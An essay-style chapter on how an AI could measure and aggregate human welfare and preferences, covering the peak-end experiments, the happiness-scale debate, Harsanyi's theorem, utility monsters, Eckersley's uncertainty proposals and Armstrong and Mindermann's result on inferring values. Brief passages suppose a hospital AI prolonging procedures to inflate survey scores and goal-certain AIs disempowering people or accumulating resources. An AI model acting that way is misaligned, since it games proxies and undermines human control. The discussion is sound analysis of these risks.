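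Gabriel therefore prefers to align AI with moral principles, which can leave users free to direct it within limits. One such principle is John Stuart Mill's, that people may do as they like unless they harm others. But in practice, the AI would align with somebody's beliefs about value, and people's beliefs differ. Gabriel concludes that the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral views could accept. The user and the bank's depositors might agree that the AI shouldn't hide the error, but disagree about how much her hopes should count against their savings.

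## Measuring satisfaction and adding it up across people

Suppose everyone agrees that an AI should maximise satisfaction as people report it in surveys. The AI still needs numbers it can add up, first over the moments of one person's experience and then across people. Adding a score of 6 to a score of 8 gives an informative total only if every step on the scale represents the same amount of satisfaction, and that amount is the same for everyone.

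### Moments and memories

An AI could measure a user's satisfaction by asking her every minute how she feels and adding up the answers, or by asking her once, at the end, how the whole experience was. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished between momentary experience (how a person feels at each instant) and remembered experience (how she judges an episode afterwards).

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) use a course of painful daily injections to explain the case for adding up moments. If nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of two injections, then the total suffering is the sum of the pain of each injection. Under this rule, an extra painful moment always makes an episode worse.

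Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether people's choices follow the rule. In the short trial, 32 male students each held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the experimenters warmed it by about one degree, which left it unpleasant but less so. The order of the two trials varied between students. They all expected a third trial and had to choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 (69%) chose the long one.

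The students also used a dial during each trial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. The average was about 8.4 at 60 seconds in both trials, and it fell to about 5.7 over the last 30 seconds of the long trial. If it fell steadily, discomfort averaged about 7 over those 30 seconds, which added about 7 × 30 = 210 to the sum. But people's later judgements of an episode depend mostly on its worst moment and its last moment, and hardly at all on how long it lasted. If the worst moment came at 60 seconds, the two trials compare as follows, where S is the sum for the first 60 seconds.

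| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of moments | S | S + 210 |
| Average of worst and last moments | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| Students who chose to repeat it | 10 | 22 |

An AI would therefore pick the short trial if it minimised the sum of moment-by-moment discomfort, and the long one if it minimised remembered discomfort.

The individual results support this explanation. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points at the end, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who had felt little or no relief, six chose the short one. In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial. Most students weren't confused about the time either, since only six thought the long trial was shorter, and one student said his choice didn't seem to make much sense.

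Kahneman and a colleague had found the same pattern in patients undergoing a colonoscopy. The procedure lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but its length did not significantly affect how bad the patients later judged it to be. A hospital AI meant to improve patients' survey answers might therefore prolong the procedure with milder discomfort at the end.

Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone who had just finished the 60 seconds would turn down a dry towel to keep a hand in slowly warming water. A memory may last for years, though, and the sum of moments can include moments spent remembering. If the worse memory of the short trial gives a student one extra unit of discomfort for more than 210 seconds over the rest of his life, the long trial has the lower sum. So the AI's choice depends on its horizon here too, and a developer who wants it to add up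 moments has to specify whether it stops counting when the hand leaves the water.

### Steps of unequal size

Most surveys ask a single question, such as how satisfied you are with your life from 0 to 10. Someone whose answer rises from 8 to 9 is presumably more satisfied than before, but that step may not be as large as the step from 2 to 3. An average treats all the steps as equal.

Suppose an AI has to choose between two policies. Under policy A, everyone would answer 6. Under policy B, half the people would answer 2 and half would answer 9. Suppose also that steps near the top of the scale represent larger differences in satisfaction than steps near the bottom. We can represent this by squaring each answer and dividing by 10. That leaves 0 and 10 unchanged and keeps the answers in order, but the step from 9 to 10 becomes 1.9 and the step from 0 to 1 becomes only 0.1.

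| | Average with equal steps | Average after stretching the top |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A (everyone answers 6) | 6 | 3.6 |
| Policy B (half answer 2, half answer 9) | 5.5 | 4.25 |

Policy A is better on one reading of the scale and policy B is better on the other, even though each person gives the same answer in both columns.

Some comparisons hold however the scale is stretched, as long as the order of the answers is preserved. If half the people under policy A answered 6 and the other half 9, at least as many people would be above any given point on the scale under A as under B, so no such stretching could put B ahead. An AI could also compare medians, because stretching the scale doesn't change which person is in the middle. But a policy that ruined the lives of the least satisfied 40% would not change the median.

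### The dispute over happiness scales

Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that this problem undermines much of the research on happiness. Many surveys offer only three answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy", so people who give the same answer may feel quite different. To estimate averages from such answers, economists commonly assume that happiness in each group follows a bell curve, and fit each curve to the share of the group that gave each answer.

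Bond and Lang's slides, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2015), give an example in which the group that looks happier has the lower estimated average. In group A, 20% are very happy, 25% pretty happy and 55% not too happy. In group B the shares are 15%, 30% and 55%. Group A looks happier because it has more very happy people and the same share of unhappy ones. But when a bell curve is fitted to each group's answers, the average is −0.18 for A and −0.14 for B. Group A's larger share of very happy people makes its curve wider, which also lowers the estimated happiness of its unhappy people.

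Even if the bell curves are right on one scale, a stretched scale can reverse the ranking. Suppose the first group has an average happiness of 1 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1, while the second has an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Replace each level of happiness h with e^(ch), where c is a positive number. This stretches the top of the scale, and more so the larger c is. For a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the new average is

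e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

The second group overtakes the first when c exceeds 2(μ₁ − μ₂)/(σ₂² − σ₁²), which is 0.4/0.44, or about 0.91. If the group with the higher average also has the wider spread, stretching the bottom of the scale reverses the ranking instead. The ranking is safe from reversal only if the spreads are exactly equal, which they almost never are in real data.

Bond and Lang examined nine areas of happiness research, including the effects of marriage, children and disability, and report that they could reverse the standard results in all nine with transformations they consider plausible. One result came from Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that helped families leave poor neighbourhoods. Those who moved were less likely to say they were "not too happy" than similar families who hadn't had the offer (17.4% against 28.8%), and slightly more likely to say they were "very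 happy". Bond and Lang still found a skewed distribution of happiness under which the two groups had the same average.

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, answer the sceptics by testing whether people's satisfaction scores predict what they do later. They used about 700,000 observations from Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia, which recorded people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year and whether they moved house, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital in the next. In 9 of 12 comparisons, the single satisfaction score predicted these events better than facts such as income, marital status and employment combined. Some margins were tiny. In Germany, the score explained 9.1% of the variation in whether people moved house, and the other facts explained 8.9%.

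Except for separations in the British data, each extra point of satisfaction reduced the chance of leaving by roughly the same amount, wherever on the scale it came. We would expect this if the steps on the scale were equal and people's readiness to leave fell evenly as their satisfaction rose. But we would see the same pattern if, for example, the step from 8 to 9 were twice as large as the step from 3 to 4, and people near the top responded half as strongly to a given change in feeling. The two effects would have to cancel out in this way for homes, jobs and health in three countries, which seems unlikely but can't be excluded.

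Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked a more useful question: how uneven would the steps have to be to overturn a result, and are people's steps that uneven? They measure unevenness as

C = (standard deviation of the steps) / (largest possible standard deviation)

C is 0 if all the steps are equal, and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. The squared scale in the policy example has a C of about 0.19, but a much less uneven scale, with a C of 0.04, would already make the two policies tie.

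To find out how people use the scale, they asked 1,127 British and American adults to mark on a line how far apart they had taken the answers from 0 to 10 to be. Among those who passed checks for attention and comprehension, the average C was 0.174. In another test, people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then gave it in ordinary units, which produced a C of about 0.14. So the squared scale is only slightly more uneven than the one an average respondent seems to use.

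Kaiser and Lepinteur re-ran the regressions in 73 economics papers, which contained 28,522 estimates of how something is associated with well-being. If any amount of stretching is allowed, about 60% of the estimates can change sign, so that an apparent increase in satisfaction becomes a decrease. With a C of up to 0.2, about 25% can. Within that limit, almost none of the estimates on which the papers based their conclusions can change sign if they were originally statistically significant at the 5% level. Kaiser and Lepinteur also found that recording satisfaction on a continuous scale gave almost the same estimates as the 11-point scale. This gives some reassurance that differences between people who give the same answer have little effect on the estimates, though less for surveys with only three answers.

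This is good evidence that Bond and Lang's reversals, while mathematically possible, are rarer in practice than they suggest, although Kaiser co-wrote both replies, so they aren't fully independent. To choose between creating jobs and raising incomes, an AI that maximises satisfaction needs to know the relative size of their effects as well as the signs, and estimates of relative size are far less stable. In a survey of 1.2 million Americans, Kaiser and Lepinteur estimated how much extra income would offset the lower satisfaction associated with unemployment for someone with an income of $54,000. The estimate was about $226,000 a year with equal steps, but could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000 with a C of 0.2.

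### One person's unit and another's

If Ann and Ben both rate their satisfaction as 6, they may not be equally satisfied. Ann may reserve 10 for perfect bliss, while Ben gives a 10 to any week without a disaster. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* describes how such doubts, which the economist Lionel Robbins pressed in 1932, led economists to define utility in terms of preferences and largely give up comparing feelings.

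Bond and Lang report that their tests consistently reject the assumption that everyone turns feelings into answers in the same way. But these tests also depend on assumptions about how happiness is distributed. In their 2016 draft, Bond and Lang state that the data for disabled and non-disabled people contradict the combination of a shared way of answering and happiness that follows a bell curve, so either assumption could be the false one.

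We can sometimes compare two people's satisfaction. If Ann has stubbed her toe and Ben has broken his leg, almost everyone would treat Ben first. We judge by their faces, their behaviour and the similarity of their nervous systems. These comparisons are rough, and they would help little if Ann and Ben both had toothache.

Comparing utilities derived from gambles is harder still, because their unit is arbitrary. If an AI adds Ann's utilities to Ben's, multiplying all of hers by 100 makes her preferences count for 100 times as much. Their choices can't show which multiple is right, because each person's choices reveal only how that person ranks the options.

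### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, on assumptions that look mild, an impartial planner has to add up people's utilities. An AI acting for several people can take the planner's place. He assumed that:

- each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms;
- the planner's preferences satisfy them too;
- if every person is indifferent between two gambles, so is the planner.

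The planner and the people must also agree on the probabilities. It follows that the planner's utility function has the form

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + constant

where uᵢ is the utility function of person i and wᵢ is a fixed weight. If the planner also has to prefer any change that somebody favours and nobody opposes, there is a set of weights that are all positive.

A simple case shows where the addition comes from. Suppose Ann and Ben each get a utility of 1 from a holiday and 0 from staying at home, whatever happens to the other. The AI can toss a coin to decide which of them goes, or toss a coin to decide whether both go or neither does. Either way, each of them has a 50% chance of a holiday, so both are indifferent, and the AI must be indifferent too. Its own utilities must therefore satisfy

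½U(Ann goes) + ½U(Ben goes) = ½U(both go) + ½U(neither goes)

If U(neither goes) is set at 0, then U(both go) = U(Ann goes) + U(Ben goes).

Critics have used the same case against the theorem. The first coin toss always leaves one person with a holiday and the other without, while the second always treats them equally. Someone who cares about equality might prefer the second even though neither Ann nor Ben does. The economist Peter Diamond objected to the assumption that the planner obeys the axioms. If there is one holiday to give away, and it would be equally good to send Ann or Ben, the axioms make tossing a coin exactly as good as sending Ann. Most people think the coin is fairer. A defender can reply that being passed over without a chance is itself bad for Ben, so the description of the outcome should include it. This reply keeps the axioms, but the AI then has to assign a number to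 unfairness.

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark questioned whether the theorem has anything to do with utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare. Harsanyi's utilities represent preferences over gambles and may not be proportional to welfare. Suppose everyone is cautious, so each person's utility is the square root of her welfare. One option gives Ann a welfare of 100 and Ben 0, and another gives them 36 each. Total welfare is 100 for the first option and 72 for the second, so a utilitarian picks the first. Total utility is 10 for the first and 12 for the second, so Harsanyi's planner, with equal weights, picks the second.

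Harsanyi's defenders answer that we have no independent way to measure distances in welfare. If a person is indifferent between one outcome and an even gamble on two others, they say, that is the best evidence that the first outcome's value to her lies halfway between the values of the other two. This is reasonable if she is deciding only about her own welfare and thinks clearly about risk, but less convincing if she simply hates gambling.

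If Ann and Ben have different beliefs, they can agree on a plan for incompatible reasons. Ann may back a joint investment because she is sure that prices will rise, and Ben because he is sure they will fall. The AI should not take their agreement as proof that the plan is good for both of them.

The theorem also does not specify the weights. An AI that meets the assumptions has to maximise some weighted sum of people's utilities, but rescaling Ann's utilities has the same effect as changing her weight. So people must choose a common scale before they can apply equal weights.

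### Choosing a common scale

Choosing a common scale for different people's utilities is called normalisation. Suppose an AI is planning an evening for Ann, who prefers the cinema, and Ben, who prefers the pub. Their choices between gambles show that, for Ann, the difference in utility between the two is 2% of the distance between the worst and best lives she can imagine. For Ben it is 1%. But Ben is rich and Ann isn't, so Ben would pay £200 to get his way and Ann only £40.

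| What the AI treats as equal for Ann and Ben | Ann's gain from the cinema | Ben's gain from the pub | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The distance from worst to best imaginable life | 0.02 | 0.01 | Cinema |
| The value of £1 | 40 | 200 | Pub |
| The distance from worst to best option tonight | 1 | 1 | Tie |

All three methods are consistent with every choice Ann and Ben would make. The first favours people with limited imaginations, because an evening out is a larger share of their range. The second favours the rich, because £1 makes less difference to them, so they will pay more for the same benefit.

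The third method is less neutral than it looks, because adding an option that nobody wants can change the result. Suppose the AI adds karaoke, which Ann would loathe, as a third option. Her scores are now 1 for the cinema, 0.8 for the pub and 0 for karaoke. Ben, who dislikes karaoke almost as much as the cinema, gives the pub 1, karaoke 0.1 and the cinema 0. The totals are 1.8 for the pub, 1 for the cinema and 0.1 for karaoke. The pub now wins, even though neither Ann nor Ben feels any differently about the pub or the cinema. Whoever writes the list of options could use this to decide where they go.

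Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, philosophers who compared several such methods, favour adjusting the scales so that everyone's utilities have the same variance. They argue that this gives each person an equal say. It may well be the fairest way to hold a vote, but an equal say isn't the same as equal satisfaction. If Ann is in agony and Ben is mildly bored, giving their utilities the same variance discards the most important fact, which is that Ann is suffering far more.

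### The utility monster

An AI that doesn't equalise people's scales has the opposite problem. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Maximising the total would then require sacrificing everyone else to the monster.

Suppose an AI has 100 loaves to share between the monster, which gains 100 units of welfare from every loaf, and Bob, who gains 1. How it divides them depends on how it combines their welfare.

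| What the AI maximises | Loaves for the monster | Loaves for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of welfare | 100 | 0 |
| The sum of the square roots of welfare | about 99 | about 1 |
| The sum of the logarithms of welfare | 50 | 50 |
| The welfare of whoever is worse off | about 1 | about 99 |

The middle two rows are versions of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when the person receiving it is worse off. People often propose it as the cure for utility monsters, but the square root barely helps Bob. The logarithm gives him half the bread, however efficient the monster is. The last rule gives him nearly all of it but reduces total welfare from 10,000 to about 198. Because this rule makes the two equally well off, a more efficient monster would get even less bread.

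Utilitarians can reply that real people aren't like the utility monster. A tenth loaf of bread does a person less good than the first, so maximising total welfare among humans usually means spreading resources fairly evenly. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have pointed out that this may not hold once digital minds are included, because someone could design them to get much more welfare than humans do from each unit of resources.

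Derek Parfit doubted that we can imagine the monster. Its life would have to be worth millions of times more than the best human life, and when we try to picture that, we probably picture a large, greedy person. If so, our sympathy for Bob is poor evidence about the case as described. Other utilitarians accept the conclusion and argue that refusing the monster's gains would be selfish if they were so great.

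An AI that relies on survey answers can't encounter a true utility monster, because nobody can score above 10, but someone can still pretend to be one. If Bob notices that he gets more bread when he answers 0 before each loaf and 10 after it, he has an incentive to exaggerate, and the AI can't tell from the answers whether he is exaggerating or is really more sensitive than other people.

Parfit also noted that we can replace the monster with something easier to imagine, a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Their total welfare can exceed that of any smaller, happier population. Judging by total welfare therefore implies that the vast population would be better, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion.

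### Eckersley's case for uncertain objectives

Eckersley (2019) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that such problems are a reason not to build an AI with a single, certain utility function for high-stakes decisions. He starts from theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about populations of different sizes. Four worlds can illustrate the simplest theorem.

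| World | Who lives there | Compared with the world above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 people with a welfare of 100 | |
| 2 | The same people at 101, plus a million people at 1 | No worse: everyone in world 1 gains, and the added lives are worth living |
| 3 | 1,001,000 people at 2 | No worse: it is equal, and a great many gain while a few lose |
| 4 | 1,001,000 people at 3 | Better: everyone has more |

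(If a million extra people aren't enough to make world 3 acceptable, we can choose a larger number.) It follows that world 4 is better than world 1. But many people also believe that some world of very happy people is at least as good as any world, however large, in which lives are barely worth living. If world 1 is that happy world, then it is at least as good as world 4, which contradicts the conclusion that world 4 is better.

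Each of the four comparisons seems right to many people, but no complete ranking of worlds can respect them all. An AI that maximises a utility function ranks worlds completely, so it must reject at least one of the four. Learning the function from human feedback wouldn't avoid this, because the result would still be a complete ranking.

Eckersley proposes letting the AI be uncertain. Its ranking could leave some pairs of worlds incomparable. He proves that it must then leave at least two of the comparisons in the cycle open, because if only one were open, the other three would form a chain and settle it. Alternatively, the AI could spread its confidence over several complete rankings. Each ranking breaks at least one of the four comparisons, so the probabilities of breaking them must add up to at least 1, and at least one must be 25% or more. For a cycle of n comparisons, this lower bound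 is 1/n.

The theorems are sound, but they cover only choices that change how many people exist, which is less than the paper's subtitle, "why your AGI should not have a utility function", suggests. An AI that shares bread between Ann and Ben, or advises on a business plan, never has to compare worlds 1 and 4. Eckersley replies that medical and military systems do affect who lives, and he conjectures that similar conflicts arise between aims such as freedom, knowledge and fairness.

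The theorems also don't rule out accepting one of the unwelcome conclusions. The philosopher Michael Huemer, for example, defends the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a contested view into a powerful system. That is a sensible point about caution and politics, but in making it he concedes that a consistent utility function exists.

Making an AI uncertain about its utility function does not by itself avoid the theorem. Suppose an AI is 70% confident in one utility function and 30% confident in another, and follows the standard rule of maximising expected utility. It then maximises 0.7u₁ + 0.3u₂, which is a single utility function with a complete ranking, so the theorem still applies. (The developer would also need a common scale for the two functions, as with Ann and Ben.) To avoid the theorem, the AI needs a different decision rule. One of Eckersley's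 suggestions is to take the action most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise to ask for supervision.

A ranking with gaps also needs a rule for how to act on it. If the AI may move to any world it doesn't rank below the present one, and its ranking doesn't compare world 2 with world 3 or world 4 with world 1, it could go from world 1 to 2, 3, 4 and back to 1 forever without making a move it considers bad. Eckersley admits that no way of acting under such uncertainty is ideal, and that an uncertain AI will still sometimes break the principles.

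Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended goals will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents uncertain of their goals won't unless the others threaten a wide range of goals. An AI that thinks people may know better than it does has a reason to leave them free to correct it. But money and computing power are useful for nearly any goal, so an AI that is unsure of its goal might gather them to keep its options open.

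Eckersley's strongest point is his advice that an AI should sometimes stop and ask a person. But that person probably shares all four of the intuitions in the cycle, and Eckersley notes that human supervisors' choices reflect the same conflict. If she has to choose between worlds 1 and 4, she will have to give up one of her intuitions, as the AI would, though other people can at least hold her to account for it.

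## Whether a utility function can represent what people value

Instead of surveying people, an AI could watch what they choose, work out a utility function that explains their choices, and maximise that function. This can fail because some common choices fit no utility function. Even when a function does fit, a very different account of the person's values can fit just as well, so the choices may not reveal which is right.

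### Allais's gambles

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices that pose a problem for expected utility theory. We can present them as lotteries in which you draw one of 100 tickets at random.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
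| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B because A makes them rich for certain. The same people often choose D over C because D's prize is five times as large and the chance of winning is nearly the same.

No utility function fits both choices. If $0 has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of v, then A has an expected utility of 1 and B has 0.89 + 0.1v, so A is better only if v is below 1.1. C has 0.11 and D has 0.1v, so D is better only if v is above 1.1. The choices break the independence axiom, which implies that tickets that pay the same in both options should make no difference. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, and without them the two choices are identical.

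An AI that fits a utility function to these choices has to treat one of them as a mistake, and the choices themselves don't determine which. If it dismisses the choice of D, it might settle on a v of 1.05, and if it dismisses the choice of A, on 1.2. Suppose it must then choose for this person between a certain $1 million, which has a utility of 1, and a 92% chance of $5 million. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.966 in the first case and 1.104 in the second, so the AI would take the certain $1 million if it had dismissed D and the gamble if it had dismissed A.

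Defenders of expected utility can reply that the table describes the outcomes too crudely. Someone who chose B and drew ticket 1 has given up a certain million, which feels worse than drawing an ordinary losing ticket. If that outcome has utility −r and v is 1.2, choosing A is consistent with choosing D as long as r is greater than 1. The regret would have to be worse than the drop from a million dollars to nothing, which is a lot of regret, though a lower v would require less. But if the AI can add a new outcome whenever a choice doesn't fit its function, no choice can count against the function, and the function predicts very little.

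People disagree about whether the usual answers are mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants gave different answers about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. An AI that asked people which of their choices to ignore could therefore get an answer that depended on which argument they had heard last.

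### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Some choices resist a utility function even when no probabilities are involved. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty, or move to one with material security and no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better. It is tempting to conclude that she ranks them equally, but the small-improvement argument, which the philosopher Ruth Chang has done much to develop, suggests otherwise:

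1. She doesn't think that moving is better than staying, or that staying is better than moving.
2. Moving with an extra $100 a year is better than moving without it.
3. The extra $100 doesn't make moving better than staying.
4. If moving and staying had been equally good, the extra $100 would have tipped the balance. So they weren't equally good.

A utility function can't reproduce this pattern. If staying and moving have the same number, moving with $100 more has a higher number than staying. If they have different numbers, one ranks above the other. Chang thinks such options stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Others call them incomparable.

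The obvious objection is that one option is better and she doesn't know which. Someone unsure whether she would be happier abroad has no reason to base the choice on $100. This is plausible for emigration, where much is unknown. Chang responds with cases where the person seems to be the authority, such as whether a cup of coffee tastes better to her than a cup of tea. If neither tastes better, and slightly improving the coffee doesn't change that, it is hard to see what fact she could be missing. Another possibility is that "better" has a vague boundary, as "bald" does, and these options are borderline cases, but the AI would still lack a single number for each option.

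Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete. They suggest representing such preferences with several numbers instead of one. Suppose staying scores 8 for freedom and 3 for security, while moving scores 2 and 9, and the extra $100 raises moving's security score to 9.1. If one option is better than another only when it scores at least as high on both and higher on one, then moving with the money is better than moving without it, but either way moving is neither better nor worse than staying. This matches her judgements, but it gives the AI no answer if she asks whether to move.

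Many systems that learn from choices don't let people decline to answer. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that someone forced to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the AI, because she may pick at random and reverse herself the next time. The AI would then mistake a gap in her preferences for carelessness.

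### The money-pump argument

One response is that people with such preferences should change them, because a trader could exploit those preferences. The simplest case is a collector who prefers painting X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If he owns Z, he will pay a dollar to swap it for Y, another to swap Y for X, and a third to get Z back. He ends up with the painting he started with and three dollars less, and the trader can begin again.

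A similar scheme works on someone who makes Allais's choices. She starts with lottery C and pays $1 to exchange it for D. The organiser then reveals whether her ticket is among the first 11. If it isn't, she has lost a dollar for nothing. If it is, she has a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, and the organiser offers to exchange this for a certain million. Suppose she likes certainty enough to pay another dollar. She then has exactly the prizes of lottery C, less a dollar or two. (If she would rather keep the gamble at that point, the organiser can start her with B, sell her A, and then sell her the gamble back.)

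Gaps in preferences look exploitable as well. Suppose the would-be emigrant has the job abroad with the extra $100. She trades it for staying at home, which she considers no worse, and then trades staying at home for the job abroad without the $100, which she also considers no worse. She now has something she considers worse than what she started with.

The argument is strong against the collector, who strictly prefers each swap and pays for all of them, but much weaker against someone whose preferences have gaps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe Elliott Thornley's reply that an agent can avoid the loss by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. The emigrant remembers that she gave up the job with the extra $100, so she rejects the same job without it. Sami Petersen has worked out a formal version of this rule. The drawback is that her choice then depends on her past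 choices as well as on the options in front of her. Johan Gustafsson defends the money pump by assuming that a rational agent's past choices make no such difference. But people often refuse a worse offer after rejecting a better one, and that doesn't seem foolish.

The person with Allais's preferences can protect herself in two ways. She can foresee that she would buy back the certain million and so refuse to pay the first dollar, but then she keeps C even though she prefers D. Or she can buy D and stick to her plan when the organiser makes his offer. If she can do that, she pays only the first dollar for the lottery she wanted.

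Consistency also has drawbacks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Modibo Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that obey the axioms while maximising the function. A person or an AI with limited time might sensibly accept an occasional bad trade. Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that the emigrant should have some complete ranking. An AI that picked the ranking and steered her towards the country at the top would be making the decision for her.

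### Why choices alone do not fix values

Suppose now that somebody's choices are perfectly orderly and the AI can predict every one of them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it still can't deduce what she values. They describe a person by two things, a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. If π is the person's policy, then

p(R) = π

The AI observes only π and has to work out both p and R. This is like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say what they are.

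Take the business owner, who ends a conversation whenever the AI criticises her plan. At least three accounts fit her behaviour.

| Account | Her reward function | Her planner | How to help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational | 1 for doing what she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest reward | Let her leave |
| She always errs | −1 for doing what she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Keep her talking |
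| She has no goals | 0 for everything | Does the same whatever the reward | Nothing helps or harms her |

In the second account, she wants to hear the criticism and gets it wrong every time. The reversals in her goals and her planner cancel out, so her behaviour is the same. Every reward function fits that behaviour, because each can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces π anyway.

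Asking her what she wants wouldn't prove which account is right, because her answer is another piece of behaviour, and a person who always errs would give the wrong answer. More observation doesn't help either, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the AI knows everything she would do. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to their paper, compares the accounts to two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data can shift the relative probability of the two theories, and for predictions it doesn't matter which we use. But an AI trying to help the business owner has to act on one of the accounts, and the table's last column shows that they call for opposite actions.

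The mistake could lead an AI to follow a policy with high regret, meaning one that falls far short of the best possible policy by the person's real reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a proof that, whatever policy an AI follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. The proof starts with the reward function R and the policy that together produce the largest regret, M. If the AI's policy also has a regret of at least M/2 under R, the claim is true. Otherwise, the AI's policy scores more than M/2 higher under R than that worst policy does. If the sign of every reward is reversed, the AI's policy scores more than M/2 lower than the other policy, so its regret under the reversed function exceeds M/2.

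### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar problem, since endless theories fit any set of data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann find that an AI that did the same would favour the wrong accounts, when the simplicity of an account is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the business owner's behaviour has 1,000 lines. Any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour also reproduce it, once a line or two of code applies the planner to the reward function. So no account can be much shorter than 1,000 lines. Each of the three accounts in the table combines the program for her behaviour with a trivial goal or planner, which adds only a few lines, so all three are among the shortest possible accounts.

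A sensible account of her would need much more detail, including how far irrelevant information sways her in each situation and what she would have chosen without it. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this extra detail makes a sensible account longer than the absurd ones, but this is a conjecture. Their evidence is that judgements about rationality vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of the questions, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring values from behaviour.

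Even if the conjecture is false, we can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible account from its exact opposite. A programmer can replace "take the best action" with "take the worst action" and change every reward to a penalty, and the program will stay about the same length. Someone could invent a programming language that makes the sensible account very short, but only if they already knew which account was sensible.

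People nevertheless guess one another's wishes all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by shared "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. People can't get these assumptions from observation alone. A developer could rule out the three absurd accounts by building in the assumption that people usually try to get what they want. The practical difficulty is choosing between reasonable accounts, such as whether the business owner hates criticism or needs only one objection.

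### The noisy-choice formula

The assumption that developers most often build in is that people usually choose what is best for them and make random mistakes. The standard formula, known as Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of choosing c proportional to

e^(β × EU(c))

where EU(c) is the expected utility of c and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to choosing the best option every time. With two options, the probability of choosing x over y is

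P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(EU(x) − EU(y))))

If β is 1 and x is better by one unit, she chooses x about 73% of the time.

Suppose a woman means to be asleep by eleven, but a streaming service plays the next episode automatically and she watches it on nine nights out of ten. An AI that uses the formula with β = 1 infers that watching is better for her than sleeping by ln(9), or about 2.2 units. But she would behave the same way if sleep were better by 1 unit and the automatic playback pushed her towards watching by 3.2. The AI should start the next episode for her if the first explanation is right, but turn the playback off if the second is. Observing her for a thousand nights would only make the AI more confident in the 2.2. Armstrong and Mindermann say that repeated errors of the same kind distort the inference because the formula treats errors as random.

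She also wants different things on different timescales. Tonight she wants to know how the story ends, but in general she wants to sleep more. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the broader point that preferences come in layers and that it is unclear which layer an AI should treat as authoritative.

The AI can also misjudge what people value by assuming the wrong β, because behaviour depends only on β multiplied by the difference in utility. A man might pick the same snack 99 times in 100 out of habit, but favour one of two operations only 70% of the time because the choice is difficult. The products are then about 4.6 and 0.85, so if the AI uses the same β for both, it will conclude that his choice of snack matters about five times as much to him as his choice of operation.

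A third problem is that the formula mishandles near-duplicate options. It keeps the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options fixed, whatever else is available. Suppose somebody chooses tea and coffee equally often, and a café starts selling the same coffee in a second kind of cup. The formula predicts that she will now choose tea only a third of the time, but she will presumably still choose it half the time. An AI that uses the formula to interpret her choices will then infer that she now likes tea more than either coffee.

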